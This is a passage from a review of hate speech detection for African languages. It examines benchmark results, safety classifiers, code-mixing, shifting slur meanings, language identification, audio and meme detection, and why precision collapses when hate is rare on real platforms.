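*Large Language Models as Detectors or Instigators of Hate Speech* (Ibrahim, Mulford and Batista-Navarro, November 2025) reported much worse results. The study collected comments on YouTube and TikTok videos by Ethiopian public figures who are often targets of online abuse. It tested models on 1,000 comments each in Amharic, Oromo, Tigrinya and English, half of them hateful, and on a fifth set that mixed English with Ethiopian languages. The prompt had English instructions and six labelled examples in the language of the comments.

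The models' accuracy ranged from 37% to 54% in the three Ethiopian languages, where guessing would give 50%, and from 66% to 91% on the English comments. GPT-4o was 87.8% accurate in English but 53.6% accurate on the comments that mixed languages.

Ibrahim and colleagues name Mistral-7B as the best model in all three Ethiopian languages because it had the highest F1. In Amharic, its F1 was 67.3, with 100% recall but only 50.7% precision, so it must have flagged all 500 hateful comments and 486 of the 500 harmless ones.

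A rule that flags everything does almost as well. Its recall is 1 and its precision is the share of hateful posts, p, so its F1 is:

F1 = 2p / (1 + p)

If half the texts are hateful, flagging every text as hate speech gives an F1 of 66.7. Mistral-7B scored only 0.6 points higher than that in Amharic, and it scored lower in Oromo (63.9) and Tigrinya (65.7).

The table shows results for Amharic. The numbers of flagged comments were calculated from precision and recall.

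| Model or rule | Comments flagged | Precision | Recall | F1 | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flag everything | 1,000 | 50.0 | 100.0 | 66.7 | 50.0 |
| Mistral-7B | 986 | 50.7 | 100.0 | 67.3 | 51.4 |
| LLaMA 3-8B | 750 | 49.3 | 74.0 | 59.2 | 49.0 |
| GPT-4o | 210 | 51.0 | 21.4 | 30.1 | 50.4 |
| Mistral-13B | 40 | 90.0 | 7.2 | 13.3 | 53.2 |
| LLaMA 3-70B | 32 | 53.1 | 3.4 | 6.4 | 50.2 |

F1 in this table mostly reflects how many comments a model flagged. GPT-4o's F1 is less than half of Mistral-7B's, but neither model reliably distinguished hateful comments from harmless ones. Mistral-13B was usually right when it flagged a comment, but it found only 36 of the 500 hateful ones.

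The largest models were among those that flagged the fewest comments. In Tigrinya, LLaMA 3-70B found one hateful comment out of 500. Ibrahim and colleagues attribute this to quantisation, which stores a model's numbers less precisely so that it fits in less memory. That is plausible, but they didn't test it by running the same models without quantisation.

Some of the published results are unreliable. DeepSeek-7B and LLaMA 3-12B have identical results in Tigrinya and in English, and each model's Amharic results are identical to the other's Oromo results. The highest accuracy in the Ethiopian languages, 53.9%, is one of these duplicated results. Excluding both models lowers the maximum to 53.2%, so the overall finding doesn't depend on them.

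The Tigrinya data has another problem. The study lists only 422 comments labelled hateful in that language, yet the test set supposedly has 500 hateful comments. Qwen-7B's accuracy there was 36.5%, far below the roughly 50% that guessing would produce on 1,000 comments. It flagged 32% of the hateful comments and 59% of the harmless ones. Misleading words in the comments could cause a consistent error like this, but so could a fault in the labels or the processing.

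*AI models for detecting and generating hate speech* (Ibrahim, Mulford and Batista-Navarro, 2026), a follow-up for policymakers, identifies gaps in Ethiopia's national AI policy. Its recommendations include better support for local languages, media literacy training and closer links between AI policy and the rules on hate speech. The case for supporting local languages doesn't depend on the exact scores, but the near-chance results are only weak evidence that language models in general can't do the task.

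### Why GPT-4o did well in one study and badly in the other

With 20 examples, GPT-4o had an F1 for hate of 67.9 on AfriHate's Amharic tweets. On the Amharic comments it had 30.1, which is no better than chance. Part of the gap arises because F1 tends to be higher when more of the posts are hateful. About 45% of AfriHate's Amharic tweets are hateful, so flagging all of them as hate would give an F1 of 62, only 6 points below GPT-4o's. But GPT-4o was clearly better than chance on the tweets, because it also scored 59.2 on abusive tweets and 70.0 on neutral ones, which it couldn't have done by flagging everything as hate.

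English instructions probably don't explain the gap between the two studies, since both used them. They may even help. *UbuntuGuard* (Abdullahi, Mgonzo and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on chatbot conversations in ten African languages, and 11 did better with the safety rules in English than with the rules translated. The number of examples doesn't explain the gap either. GPT-4o scored 61.8 on AfriHate's Amharic tweets with no examples, but its F1 stayed between 7 and 31 when Ibrahim and colleagues gave it zero to six examples in a trial on 150 Amharic comments.

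The definition and labels may account for some of the difference. Ibrahim and colleagues define hate speech by a protected target, a type of abuse such as an insult or threat, and a form such as a slur or irony. A model that applied this definition strictly would flag fewer comments, but its precision should rise, and GPT-4o's precision was only 51%. Their prompt also had only two labels, so an insult with no protected target had to count as "no hate", whereas AfriHate has a separate label for abuse. Confusing insults with hate would cause false alarms but wouldn't explain why GPT-4o missed 79% of the hateful comments, and the same definition and labels worked well in English.

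That leaves the comments themselves and how people labelled them. Researchers found most of AfriHate's Amharic tweets by searching for hateful or abusive words, which give a model obvious clues. A comment under a video may make sense only to someone who has watched the video, but GPT-4o received only the comment's text.

The labels may also be less consistent. In earlier work with the same annotators, kappa for agreement on Amharic posts ranged from 0.32 to 0.46. Annotators had to match on the target, type and form of the hate, so agreement on whether a post was hateful at all was probably higher. The researchers never measured agreement on Oromo or Tigrinya posts. Inconsistent labels are unlikely to be the whole explanation, though, since the models did well in English, where kappa was also only 0.46.

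Running one prompt on both datasets would help separate these explanations. Outside researchers can't do this because the platforms' terms prevent Ibrahim and colleagues from sharing the comments.

### Newer models and safety classifiers

All the scores above for prompted models come from older models, and tests on other tasks suggest that newer ones understand African languages better. *AfriSUD* (2026) tests models on labelling each word in a sentence as a noun, verb or other part of speech. With five examples, accuracy across nine African languages averaged 78.6% for GPT-4o, 83.8% for GPT-5.2 and 86.7% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. In Swahili, it rose from 72.7% for GPT-4o to 87.4% for Gemini. GPT-4o's hate speech scores therefore probably understate what current models can do, although labelling parts of speech is a different task from recognising slurs.

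The closest large test of 2026 models, *AfriGuard* (Azime, Alabi and colleagues, 2026), uses requests to a chatbot instead of social media posts. Models labelled the requests as safe or unsafe in ten African languages, including Amharic, Hausa and Swahili but not Kinyarwanda. Another AI model, Grok 3, wrote the requests in English, and native speakers reviewed the Google Translate versions. These requests are likely to be tidier than real posts, with fewer spelling variants and less slang.

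Commercial models generally did well at recognising harmful requests but much worse at sorting requests into ten categories of harm, where even GPT-5.6 Luna and Gemini 3.6 Flash had an F1 of only about 59. The second task therefore seems much harder, and a hate speech detector has to do both.

Azime and colleagues also tested safety classifiers, models built to screen messages to and from chatbots. Nearly half scored 53.1 or less on the safe-or-unsafe task, barely better than guessing. Llama Guard and WildGuard tended to miss harmful requests, while most of the others tended to flag safe ones.

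Training on African languages seems to matter more here than safety training. ShieldGemma 9B, a safety classifier, averaged 53.1, while a general-purpose model of the same size with extra training on African languages averaged 90.6. A fine-tuned AfroXLMR with 270 million parameters was also competitive with much larger models.

Abdullahi and colleagues found a similar weakness when models classified chatbot conversations by whether the chatbot had broken a set of safety rules. The table shows F1 with everything in English and with both the conversation and the rules in an African language.

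| Model | Type | English | African languages |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-safeguard 20B | Safety classifier | 97.3 | 78.3 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard 120B | Safety classifier | 95.1 | 52.0 |
| CultureGuard | Multilingual safety classifier | 86.8 | 67.0 |
| PolyGuard | Multilingual safety classifier | 58.3 | 60.9 |
| Llama Guard 3 | Safety classifier | 50.2 | 37.6 |
| DeepSeek-3.1 | General-purpose model | 98.4 | 80.6 |

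The researchers generated a compliant and a rule-breaking version of each conversation, so about half of the test conversations should contain a violation. A classifier that flagged every conversation would then score about 67. Only two of the eight safety classifiers in the study clearly beat that in African languages: gpt-oss-safeguard 20B and DynaGuard, which scored 75.4. The multilingual classifiers were not specifically trained on African languages, so a "multilingual" label is little evidence of how well a product works in Hausa.

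Safety classifiers also performed poorly on real posts. *ALTO* tested gpt-oss-safeguard, Google's Perspective API and an older hate speech model on posts about gender-based violence. The models had poor recall and often missed covert abuse in Swahili, Arabic and French, with markedly higher error rates in Swahili.

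## Which features of language and context cause the errors?

Many errors happen because a word has a different meaning in the post than in the training data. Others happen because the meaning depends on facts that the post leaves out, or because software has garbled the text before the detector receives it. More labelled posts would help with only some of these problems.

### Words that change meaning

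The Hausa word *aboki* is a friendly term in northern Nigeria but sometimes an insult in the south. Similarly, Elswah notes that the Swahili word *shoga* can mean "friend" in Tanzania but is more likely to mean a gay person in Kenya. A model trained on Kenyan posts that use *shoga* to attack gay people may flag a Tanzanian greeting a friend, while one trained on Tanzanian posts may learn that the word is harmless and miss a Kenyan attack. Training on both helps only if the rest of the post shows which meaning applies, and a post of four or five words may be too short to do so.

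Words in unrelated languages can also have the same spelling by chance. Tonneau, Quinta de Castro and colleagues (2024) found in *NAIJAHATE* that a model fine-tuned on US posts gave very high hate scores to tweets containing "ya k\*ke". This is Hausa for "how are you", but the second word is spelled like an American slur against Jewish people. The same encoder fine-tuned on Nigerian tweets did not make this mistake.

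Tonneau and colleagues also compared the two versions on about 2,000 Nigerian tweets that various models had ranked as likely hate. Half of the tweets were hateful, so a random ranking would have an average precision of about 50%. The US-trained version scored 52% and the Nigerian-trained one 85%. Local labels can therefore fix much of this problem if they cover enough kinds of hate. A third version, trained only on Nigerian tweets about Fulani herders, scored 69% and did badly on hate against women.

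Words also change meaning over time. In January 2024 Meta added *tugeges*, a Kikuyu word, to its list of slurs for Swahili-speaking markets, because people had used it to insult Kikuyu voters during Kenya's 2022 election. By early 2025 many Kenyans used the word for anyone who follows a politician blindly, according to *Comment on Kenyan Politics Using a Designated Slur* by the Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's moderation decisions. In the case it describes, Meta's software removed a Facebook comment that applied the word to a politician's supporters, and a human reviewer upheld the removal. Meta took the word off the list after the Board asked about it, and restored the comment five months after it was posted.

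*Tugeges* was once a harsher word. In a public comment on the case, TLJT (2025) blamed it and another coded term, *madoadoa* (literally "spots"), for violence between groups around the 2022 election. A classifier trained on posts from that year could make the same error as Meta's list. Training it on newer labelled posts would correct the error, but it would need updating again if the meaning changed.

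### Mixed languages, Sheng and spelling

A model fine-tuned on one language may miss an insult in another, even when both languages appear in the same sentence. This matters in Kenya, where people often mix languages.

Mixing languages seems to reduce accuracy much less when the training data includes mixed-language text. *EkoHate* (Ilevbare, Alabi and colleagues, 2024) contains 3,398 labelled tweets from the 2023 election for governor of Lagos, Nigeria. About 63% are in English, 26% mix languages, 7% are in Nigerian Pidgin and the rest are in Yorùbá. The table gives F1 by language for an English encoder fine-tuned on these tweets.

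| Labels | English | Mixed | Nigerian Pidgin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal, offensive | 94.7 | 95.4 | 82.3 |
| Normal, abusive, hateful | 77.5 | 78.0 | 57.5 |
| Normal, abusive, hateful, contempt | 68.9 | 64.2 | 60.4 |

The model did about as well on mixed tweets as on English ones, except in the task with four labels. It did worst on Pidgin, which had far fewer examples. GPT-4o's accuracy was near chance on comments that mix English with Ethiopian languages, but it was no better on comments in Amharic, so this doesn't contradict the result for mixed tweets.

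Sheng is harder to keep up with. *RideKE* (2025) traces it to young people in Nairobi's working-class Eastlands, who blended Swahili, English and other Kenyan languages. Researchers told Elswah that songs, memes and political events keep adding new words, and that usage differs between parts of the city. They also struggle to find annotators who know Sheng. Some Swahili researchers ask students or friends to label posts, and others use ChatGPT, which may not recognize the newest slang.

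Some mixed-language Kenyan data exists. *State of NLP in Kenya* (2024) lists Ombui and colleagues' election dataset as 260,000 tweets in Swahili, English and other local languages. But a single large collection of Sheng would soon be out of date, so labelling a few hundred new posts every few months might be more useful.

Inconsistent spelling causes errors because a tokeniser breaks an unfamiliar spelling into different pieces, so the model may not recognise a word that was in its training data under another spelling. Yorùbá uses accents and dots to distinguish words, but people often leave them out when typing. Wolof spelling is also irregular, and the language is written in both Latin script and an Arabic-based script called Ajami. Mbaye and colleagues say Ajami is common among people who attended Quranic schools and can't read French. The Ajami collection that covers the most Senegalese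 languages has fewer than 70 rows per language.

Results from Hindi give a rough idea of how much script matters. Sabadin, Harding and Kingston (2026), in *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical*, tested five open systems on short cases in 11 languages. The Hindi cases were in Latin letters, so a list of offensive words in Hindi's own script matched none of them. A small safety classifier missed 72% of the hateful Hindi cases that contained no slurs or swearing, compared with 15% in English. The study had no version in Hindi script, so it isn't clear how much of this gap comes from the script and how much from the language. Amharic typed in Latin letters could cause a similar problem.

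### Sending a post to the wrong model

A system with a separate classifier or word list for each language must first identify each post's language. If a mostly English post contains a Kinyarwanda slur and the system labels it as English, the post goes to the English classifier, whose training data may not include the slur. The same mistake can keep a post out of a training set, which is partly why Muhammad and colleagues built their own language identifier for AfriHate.

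Ajayi, Umwari and colleagues (2025), in *Language Diversity*, tested three tools on news articles and posts from three Reddit forums. GlotLID covers more than 1,600 language varieties, AfroLID covers 517 African ones, and Llama 3.3 is a general-purpose language model. The table shows how often each tool chose the African language.

| Language | News articles (all three tools) | Reddit: GlotLID | Reddit: AfroLID | Reddit: Llama 3.3 | Reddit posts mostly in English |
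|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yorùbá | 100% | 22% | 36% | 8% | 87% |
| Kinyarwanda | 91–100% | 2% | 63% | 2% | 97% |
| Amharic | 99–100% | 8% | 22% | 16% | 97% |

Most of the Reddit posts were in English with some words from the other language, so "English" was often a reasonable label and the low figures are not error rates. AfroLID's 63% for Kinyarwanda isn't a success either, because it has to label every post as an African language. The main problem is that a tool with one label per post discards the other language, which may contain the insult.

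A tool can also fail because it doesn't cover a language. It then tends to choose the most closely related language it does cover. For example, a tool that covers Kinyarwanda but not Kirundi, the very similar language of Burundi, would probably label Kirundi posts as Kinyarwanda. In *AFROSCOPE*, Kwon, Elmadany and Abdul-Mageed (2026) tried to reduce such errors by covering 640 African languages. Their best system had a macro F1 of 96.7 on web text in 25 languages, but 77.9 on human rights texts in 117. More than half of the training sentences come from the Bible, which is written very differently from tweets.

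Broader data should help here, but developers can also avoid the problem by training one model on all the languages together, as with the pooled AfriHate model. Such a model can classify a post without first identifying its language. A platform would still need to identify the language to choose a human reviewer.

### Hate without slurs, and slurs without hate

Implicit hate attacks a group without using a slur or an open insult. One of the Lagos tweets told someone to "leave Lagos and return to Anambra" and called them mad. Anambra is a mostly Igbo state, so the tweet tells an Igbo person they don't belong in Lagos without using the word "Igbo". Ilevbare and colleagues' model labelled it abusive instead of hateful.

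Models trained on one country's political tweets are worse at detecting hate in another's. A model trained on tweets about the 2020 US election had an F1 score for hate of 34 on the Lagos tweets, compared with 89 for the model trained on Lagos tweets. The Lagos model scored 38 on the US tweets, compared with 61 for a US-trained model. These gaps may come partly from differences in how the two teams defined and labelled hate.

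The opposite error is to flag people who quote hate to condemn it. Meta's policy allows this when the intention is clear, but matching words against a list doesn't reveal intention. *HateCheck* (2020) introduced tests for such errors, using harmless sentences worded much like hateful ones, such as "I love immigrants" alongside "I hate immigrants". *Multilingual HateCheck* (2022) extended the tests to ten more languages and included replies that quote hate to oppose it.

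Sabadin and colleagues used both sets of tests. Arabic is the only one of the 11 languages that AfriHate also covers, in two dialects. The smallest safety classifier they tested, the 0.6-billion-parameter version of Qwen3Guard, flagged about 65% of the replies that opposed hate. The table compares it with the 8-billion-parameter version. The ranking score is the chance that the model rates a random implicit-hate case above a random harmless one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. For native speakers, the score is their average accuracy on the two types of case.

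| Language | Implicit hate missed (8B) | Harmless cases flagged (8B) | Ranking score (0.6B) | Ranking score (8B) | Native speakers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 8.6% | 26.2% | 0.73 | 0.84 | 0.99 |
| Spanish | 9.3% | 30.5% | 0.67 | 0.81 | 0.93 |
| Arabic | 63.4% | 28.7% | 0.55 | 0.59 | 0.86 |
| Hindi (Latin letters) | 77.1% | 19.9% | 0.54 | 0.54 | 0.92 |

The larger model was much better in English and Spanish but barely better in Arabic and not at all in Hindi. Another classifier, PolyGuard, missed only 16% of the implicit hate in Arabic, but it also flagged 69% of the harmless cases. PolyGuard was trained on both Arabic and Hindi, so including a language in the training data wasn't enough for accurate detection. Developers often machine-translate English safety data, which wouldn't teach a model how Arabic speakers hint at hate.

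The classifiers that produced these results were built to screen requests to chatbots, not social media posts, and two of the three researchers work for Tuteliq, which builds safety systems. Even so, the gap between languages is large enough to suggest that a bigger model alone won't solve the problem in Amharic or Hausa.

Labelled pairs of similar posts, one hateful and one not, would probably help more than a larger random collection. Native speakers would have to label them carefully, because people can make the same mistake as models. The Toloka workers, for example, mislabelled the call to end genocide against the Amhara.

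### The border between abuse and hate

Ilevbare and colleagues' model had an F1 score for hate of 89.2 when every tweet was either normal or hateful, but 55.4 when it also had to recognise abusive tweets. Detecting hostility is nearly enough to separate hateful tweets from normal ones, but separating them from abusive tweets also requires working out whether the hostility is about a group.

People also find this difficult. The two annotators agreed only moderately (kappa = 0.43), and some of their final labels are debatable. One tweet wished that Ogun, the Yorùbá god of iron and war, would kill a politician, and mentioned 20 October 2020, when soldiers fired on protesters in Lagos. The annotators labelled it hateful, but the model's label, abusive, is arguably better because the tweet attacks one person and names no group.

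Clearer guidelines might settle such cases, but labelling more posts under the same guidelines would not. Annotators could, for example, be required to name the group under attack before choosing "hate". Ilevbare and colleagues instead added a fourth label, contempt, for tweets that express strong dislike in neutral words, such as one telling the governor that he would still lose office. This label reflects a real feature of political argument, but it also gives the model another distinction to learn.

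### Speech and memes

Text classifiers can't directly process radio programmes or the sound in videos. *Towards hate speech detection in low-resource languages* (Jacobs, Rakotonirina and colleagues, 2023) compares two ways to find keywords in Swahili and Wolof audio.

The first method is speech recognition. The researchers took a model pretrained on half a million hours of speech in 128 languages and fine-tuned it on transcribed recordings in the target language. The model then transcribes new audio, and a program searches the transcripts for the keywords.

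The second method needs no transcripts in the target language. The researchers trained a model on five other languages, including Czech and Tamil, to give recordings of the same word similar vectors. They collected ten recordings of each keyword and averaged their vectors. To search new audio, the system cuts it into short overlapping pieces, converts each piece into a vector and counts a match when the angle between that vector and the keyword's average vector is small.

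The researchers first tested both methods on clean recordings of people reading aloud. They then searched 19,716 clips from three Kenyan radio stations for 14 inflammatory Swahili words, such as *mende* (cockroaches) and *panga* (machete). A Swahili speaker checked 100 clips from each system to see whether they contained a keyword.

| Method | Audio in the target language | F1, Swahili readings | F1, Wolof readings | Precision, Kenyan radio | Radio clips with music |
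|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speech recognition | 30 hours | 98.0 | 90.0 | 52% | 30% |
| Speech recognition | 1 hour | 85.1 | 82.7 | 42% | 29% |
| Speech recognition | 5 minutes | 58.9 | 60.0 | 36% | 17% |
| Matching recordings | About 1 minute | 56.6 | 50.2 | 45% | 2% |

On radio, the best speech recogniser's precision was 52%, compared with 98% on clean recordings. Music seems to be part of the reason. The matching method looks almost as good as a speech recogniser with 30 hours of training, but the comparison favoured it because the researchers checked its 100 most confident matches and a random 100 from each speech recogniser, which gave no confidence scores. With only 100 clips per system, a 7-point gap could also be due to chance. Nobody transcribed the radio clips, so the share of keywords each system missed is unknown.

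Even a correct keyword match is not necessarily hate speech. Jacobs and colleagues give the example "do not kill your neighbour", which contains "kill" but is a plea for peace. Their system would therefore pass its matches to human moderators. Transcribed radio that includes music and background noise would probably improve keyword search, but deciding whether a speaker is inciting violence is a separate task.

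Extracting a meme's caption from the image (optical character recognition) may not be enough to detect hate. *Detecting and Mitigating Hateful Content in Multimodal Memes with Vision-Language Models* (2025) points out that a harmless picture and a harmless caption can be hateful together, and includes a hateful meme that GPT-4o classified as harmless.

The Amharic meme project at the University of Hamburg and Bahir Dar University analyses text and image together. *Detecting and Understanding Hateful Contents in Memes Through Captioning and Visual Question-Answering* (Anaissi, Akram and colleagues, 2025) describes a more elaborate system, which extracts the text, writes a neutral description of the picture, retrieves relevant background and asks a model a series of questions about symbols and context. It beat simpler models on a set of Facebook memes. To use it for Amharic, developers would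 need software that reliably reads Ethiopic script from images and a source of background on Ethiopian politics.

### Supplying the missing context

Labelling more posts won't remove every error, because two identical posts can have different meanings. If a Tanzanian and a Kenyan write the same short sentence with *shoga*, a text-only model gives both the same score. It would need the author's country, the post being answered or the earlier conversation to tell them apart. Sabadin and colleagues warn that using such context means analysing more of people's ordinary private messages.

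Adding background knowledge is less intrusive. *Leveraging LLMs for Context-Aware Implicit Textual and Multimodal Hate Speech Detection* (2025) tests a method in which a language model writes background information about a post and a classifier receives both. For the Lagos tweet, useful background would be that most people in Anambra are Igbo. The method depends on what the language model learned in training, so it is likely to work better for a Nigerian state than for a month-old Sheng word.

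## Do benchmark scores hold on ordinary posts, where hate is rare?

Benchmark scores don't hold on ordinary posts, mainly because researchers build test sets with a much larger share of hateful posts. Precision, the share of flagged posts that are hateful, drops as hate gets rarer. Suppose a detector catches 80% of hateful posts and wrongly flags 5% of all other posts. In a test set of 1,000 posts, half of them hateful, it flags 400 hateful posts and 25 others, so its precision is 94%. On Nigerian Twitter, about 0.16% of posts are hateful. Among 100,000 posts there, the same detector flags 128 hateful posts and 4,992 others, so its precision is 2.5%.

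If R is recall, f is the share of non-hateful posts that the detector flags, and p is prevalence, then:

Precision = R × p / (R × p + f × (1 − p))

The table applies this formula to 100,000 posts, with R at 80% and f at 5% throughout.

| Share of posts that are hateful | Where this share occurs | Hateful posts flagged | Other posts flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | Ibrahim and colleagues' test sets | 40,000 | 2,500 | 94% |
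| 45% | AfriHate, Amharic | 36,000 | 2,750 | 93% |
| 5% | AfriHate, Hausa | 4,000 | 4,750 | 46% |
| 0.16% | Random Nigerian tweets | 128 | 4,992 | 2.5% |

To reach 50% precision in the last row, the detector could flag only one in 780 non-hateful posts, instead of one in 20.

The pooled AfriHate model has an F1 of 78.2 for hate in Amharic. If its precision and recall are both about 78%, it flags roughly 18% of the tweets that aren't hateful. If only 0.16% of posts were hateful, fewer than 1% of the posts it flagged would be hateful.

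That estimate is probably too pessimistic. About half of the non-hateful Amharic tweets in AfriHate are abusive, and many of the others turned up in keyword searches. A typical post about football or a birthday is easier to recognise as harmless, so the model should flag a smaller share of ordinary posts. But its recall could also drop, because people often express hate without the words that researchers search for. To measure both changes, researchers have to label posts drawn at random from a platform.

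### A random sample of Nigerian tweets

Tonneau and colleagues did this for Nigeria with NaijaHate, a dataset of 35,976 labelled tweets. They started with 2.2 billion tweets posted from 2007 to 2023 by 2.8 million users with a profile location in Nigeria. They then drew two separate random samples of 100 million tweets from these, one for finding training examples and one for testing.

NaijaHate mainly tests how well models detect hate in Nigerian English, because most of its text is in English. When annotators checked the language of 500 random tweets, 77% were in English, 7% in Nigerian Pidgin, 1% in Hausa and 1% in Yorùbá.

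The four annotators came from the country's largest ethnic groups. Three of them labelled each tweet as hateful, offensive or neutral, and all three agreed on 90% of the tweets. The dataset has four parts.

| Part | Tweets | How the researchers chose them | Hateful | Hateful tweets without a search keyword |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stratified | 1,607 | Keywords | About a third | 7.5% |
| Active learning | 2,405 | A model's rankings, over 25 rounds | 25% | 72.5% |
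| Top-scored | 1,965 | High scores from ten models | 50% | 70.8% |
| Random | 29,999 | At random | 0.16% | 93.8% |

For the stratified part, the researchers paired 89 hateful words with the names of 12 groups, such as Igbo, Muslims and women, and took up to four tweets for each pair. They also took up to 50 tweets for each of five words that merge a hateful word with a group's name, such as "fulanimal". They included 50 random tweets that named each group to keep a model from treating the name as a sign of hate.

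The active-learning part began with a model trained on the stratified tweets. This model ranked the 100 million training tweets, and annotators labelled 100 from the top tenth. The researchers added these to the training data, retrained the model and repeated the process. They wanted to find more hate, including hate without the listed words, whereas *ALTO* looked for uncertain or unusual posts.

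The last column of the table shows that a keyword search finds little ordinary hate. Only about three of the 49 hateful tweets in the random part contained a search keyword. AfriHate's keyword lists are different and often longer, but training a model on tweets found with them may still give it few examples of the hate that people usually post.

### How far the scores fell

The researchers trained most of their models on the stratified and active-learning tweets. They tested these models on a held-out tenth of those tweets, on the top-scored part and on the random part. The table gives average precision for the hateful class, in percent.

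| Model | Labels used for fine-tuning | Held-back tweets | Top-scored tweets | Random tweets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERTweet | NaijaHate | 83.6 | 88.5 | 34.0 |
| NaijaXLM-T | NaijaHate | 83.4 | 89.3 | 33.7 |
| DeBERTaV3 | NaijaHate | 82.3 | 85.3 | 29.7 |
| AfroXLMR | NaijaHate | 79.7 | 86.1 | 24.7 |
| AfriBERTa | NaijaHate | 70.1 | 80.1 | 12.5 |
| Perspective API | Not public | – | 60.2 | 4.3 |
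| GPT-3.5 | None | – | 60.3 | 3.1 |

The best models fell from between 83% and 90% on selected tweets to about 34% on random ones. Some of this drop occurs because the score depends on how common hate is. A random ranking would score about 50% on the top-scored tweets and 0.16% on the random ones, so 34% is roughly 200 times better than chance. The best models rank hateful tweets towards the top of a very long list, but they rank many harmless tweets above them.

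Automatic removal is impractical because no threshold gave NaijaXLM-T both precision and recall above 0.5. Its best F1 was 0.395. A model could get that score if it flagged 47 of the 30,000 tweets, was right about 19 and missed the other 30 hateful ones. Most of its flags, 28 of the 47, would be wrong, even though it would wrongly flag fewer than one in 1,000 non-hateful tweets, compared with 5% in the opening example. Tonneau and colleagues recommend human review instead, and estimate that reviewers would have to read 1% of all tweets to find 60% of the hateful ones.

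Offensive tweets probably account for much of the problem. They made up 1.6% of the random sample, outnumbering hateful tweets ten to one, and they often contain the same insults.

The GPT-3.5 result is a weak guide to what prompted models can do. The prompt didn't define hate speech. The researchers scored each tweet by prompting the model five times and counting how often it labelled the tweet "hateful". This allows only six scores, so many tweets tie and the ranking is crude. The model is also several generations old. But GPT-5.1, a much newer model, still reached high recall only at very low precision on random tweets in eight languages, according to *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation*.

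All the results for random tweets depend on 49 hateful ones. If a model finds 60% of them, its recall has a margin of error of about 14 percentage points. Prevalence could plausibly be anywhere from 0.12% to 0.22%. Twitter may also have deleted some hateful tweets before the researchers collected the data, which would make the true prevalence higher. The drop from over 80% to about 34% is far too large to be chance, but small differences between the top models could be.

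A detector this inaccurate can still help identify people who repeatedly post hate. For the experiment in *Celebrity messages reduce online hate and limit its spread*, researchers used NaijaXLM-T to select users who had posted, shared or liked at least two tweets with a hate score above 0.9 and a likely ethnic target. They checked 50 of these users by hand and found that about 80% had clearly engaged in ethnic hate. Requiring two high-scoring tweets probably removed many false alarms. The check doesn't show how many hateful users the method missed.

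### What local text, local labels and variety added

NaijaXLM-T is XLM-R further pretrained on the 2.2 billion Nigerian tweets. To isolate the effect of local text, the researchers also trained a version on only 198 million of them, the same number used to train the multilingual encoder XLM-T. On random tweets, the 198-million-tweet version scored 33.1% and XLM-T 22.5%, so local text added about 11 points. Using all 2.2 billion tweets added less than one more point.

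The full model had already processed the test tweets as unlabelled text, because they came from the same collection. This probably didn't help it much, since the smaller version had processed fewer than a tenth of them and scored almost the same.

Local pretraining wasn't essential, though, since BERTweet, a model trained from scratch on English tweets, did just as well. It benefits from a vocabulary built for tweets and from the large share of English on Nigerian Twitter. Neither advantage would carry over to Hausa or Amharic, so local pretraining may matter more for those languages.

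The choice of labels made an even bigger difference. The table shows XLM-T's results on the random tweets after fine-tuning on four different datasets.

| Labels used for fine-tuning | Average precision |
|---|---|
| HateXplain, mostly US posts | 0.6 |
| HSCodeMix, Nigerian tweets about protests and the 2023 election | 1.9 |
| HERDPhobia, Nigerian tweets about Fulani herders | 3.3 |
| NaijaHate | 22.5 |

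Local labels helped only slightly when they covered one or two events or a single target. NaijaHate covers many more kinds of hate, but it also has an advantage because the same annotators labelled the training and test tweets under the same definition. A model trained on an equally broad dataset from another team would probably score lower.

To test the effect of variety, the researchers cut the stratified and active-learning parts to the same size and the same share of hate. Every model they compared did better after training on the more varied active-learning tweets. The gain was largest for BERTweet and DeBERTaV3, which had not been specifically trained on African text. When trained on the less varied stratified tweets, NaijaXLM-T, which was pretrained on local text, clearly beat BERTweet. Local pretraining therefore seems to make up for some of what a keyword search misses, which could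 help with languages whose only labelled data came from such searches.

### Kenya, Nigeria and the United States on the same day

*HateDay* (Tonneau, Liu and colleagues, 2024) allows a similar test across countries. It uses random samples of all tweets posted in the 24 hours from 21 September 2022, including 20,000 each from Kenya, Nigeria, India and the United States, based on the locations in users' profiles. Three annotators per country labelled every tweet. Unlike NaijaHate, HateDay counts attacks on political groups as hate.

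The table gives average precision in percent. "Existing datasets" are earlier hate speech datasets for each country, most of which contain far more hate than a random sample.

| | Kenya | Nigeria | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of tweets that are hateful | 0.2% | 0.3% | 0.5% |
| Perspective API, existing datasets | 31.6 | 44.1 | 58.9 |
| Perspective API, random tweets | 9.1 | 8.6 | 12.3 |
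| Best open classifier, existing datasets | None found | 65.7 | 38.2 |
| Best open classifier, random tweets | None found | 30.9 | 9.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, random tweets | 1.5 | 2.6 | 4.9 |
| Aya 23 8B, random tweets | 0.8 | 1.6 | 4.7 |

The study's appendix gives two lower US figures, 52.9 for Perspective on existing datasets and 8.2 for the best open classifier on random tweets.

Perspective did poorly in Kenya, Nigeria and the United States. Its scores for Kenya and Nigeria have margins of error of more than 6 points, so they don't show that it works worse there than in the United States. Hate was also more common in the US sample, which makes high average precision easier to reach.

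Kenya's main disadvantage is a lack of alternatives. Tonneau and colleagues searched Hugging Face, the main site for sharing open models, and found no hate speech classifier built for the country. They did find one for Nigeria, NaijaXLM-T, which scored more than three times as high as Perspective.

That 30.9% needs some caution. Its published margin of error is only 1.3 points, which looks too small for a sample with about 60 hateful tweets. HateDay's annotators also used guidelines based partly on those used to label NaijaXLM-T's training data. The later audit of 540,000 tweets used labels that followed Twitter's own policy. Perspective was the best model on Nigerian tweets in that audit and scored just 5%, so NaijaXLM-T can't have scored higher. Twitter's narrower definition of hate may explain some of the drop, but the drop is too large for 31% to be treated as NaijaXLM-T's normal performance.

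The targets of hate differed between countries. Political hate was common in the US sample and less common in the Nigerian one. The Kenyan sample had no religious hate, but it contained only 31 hateful tweets. Even if a tenth of Kenyan hate were religious, a sample that small would contain none about 4% of the time.

### Why models fail on random tweets

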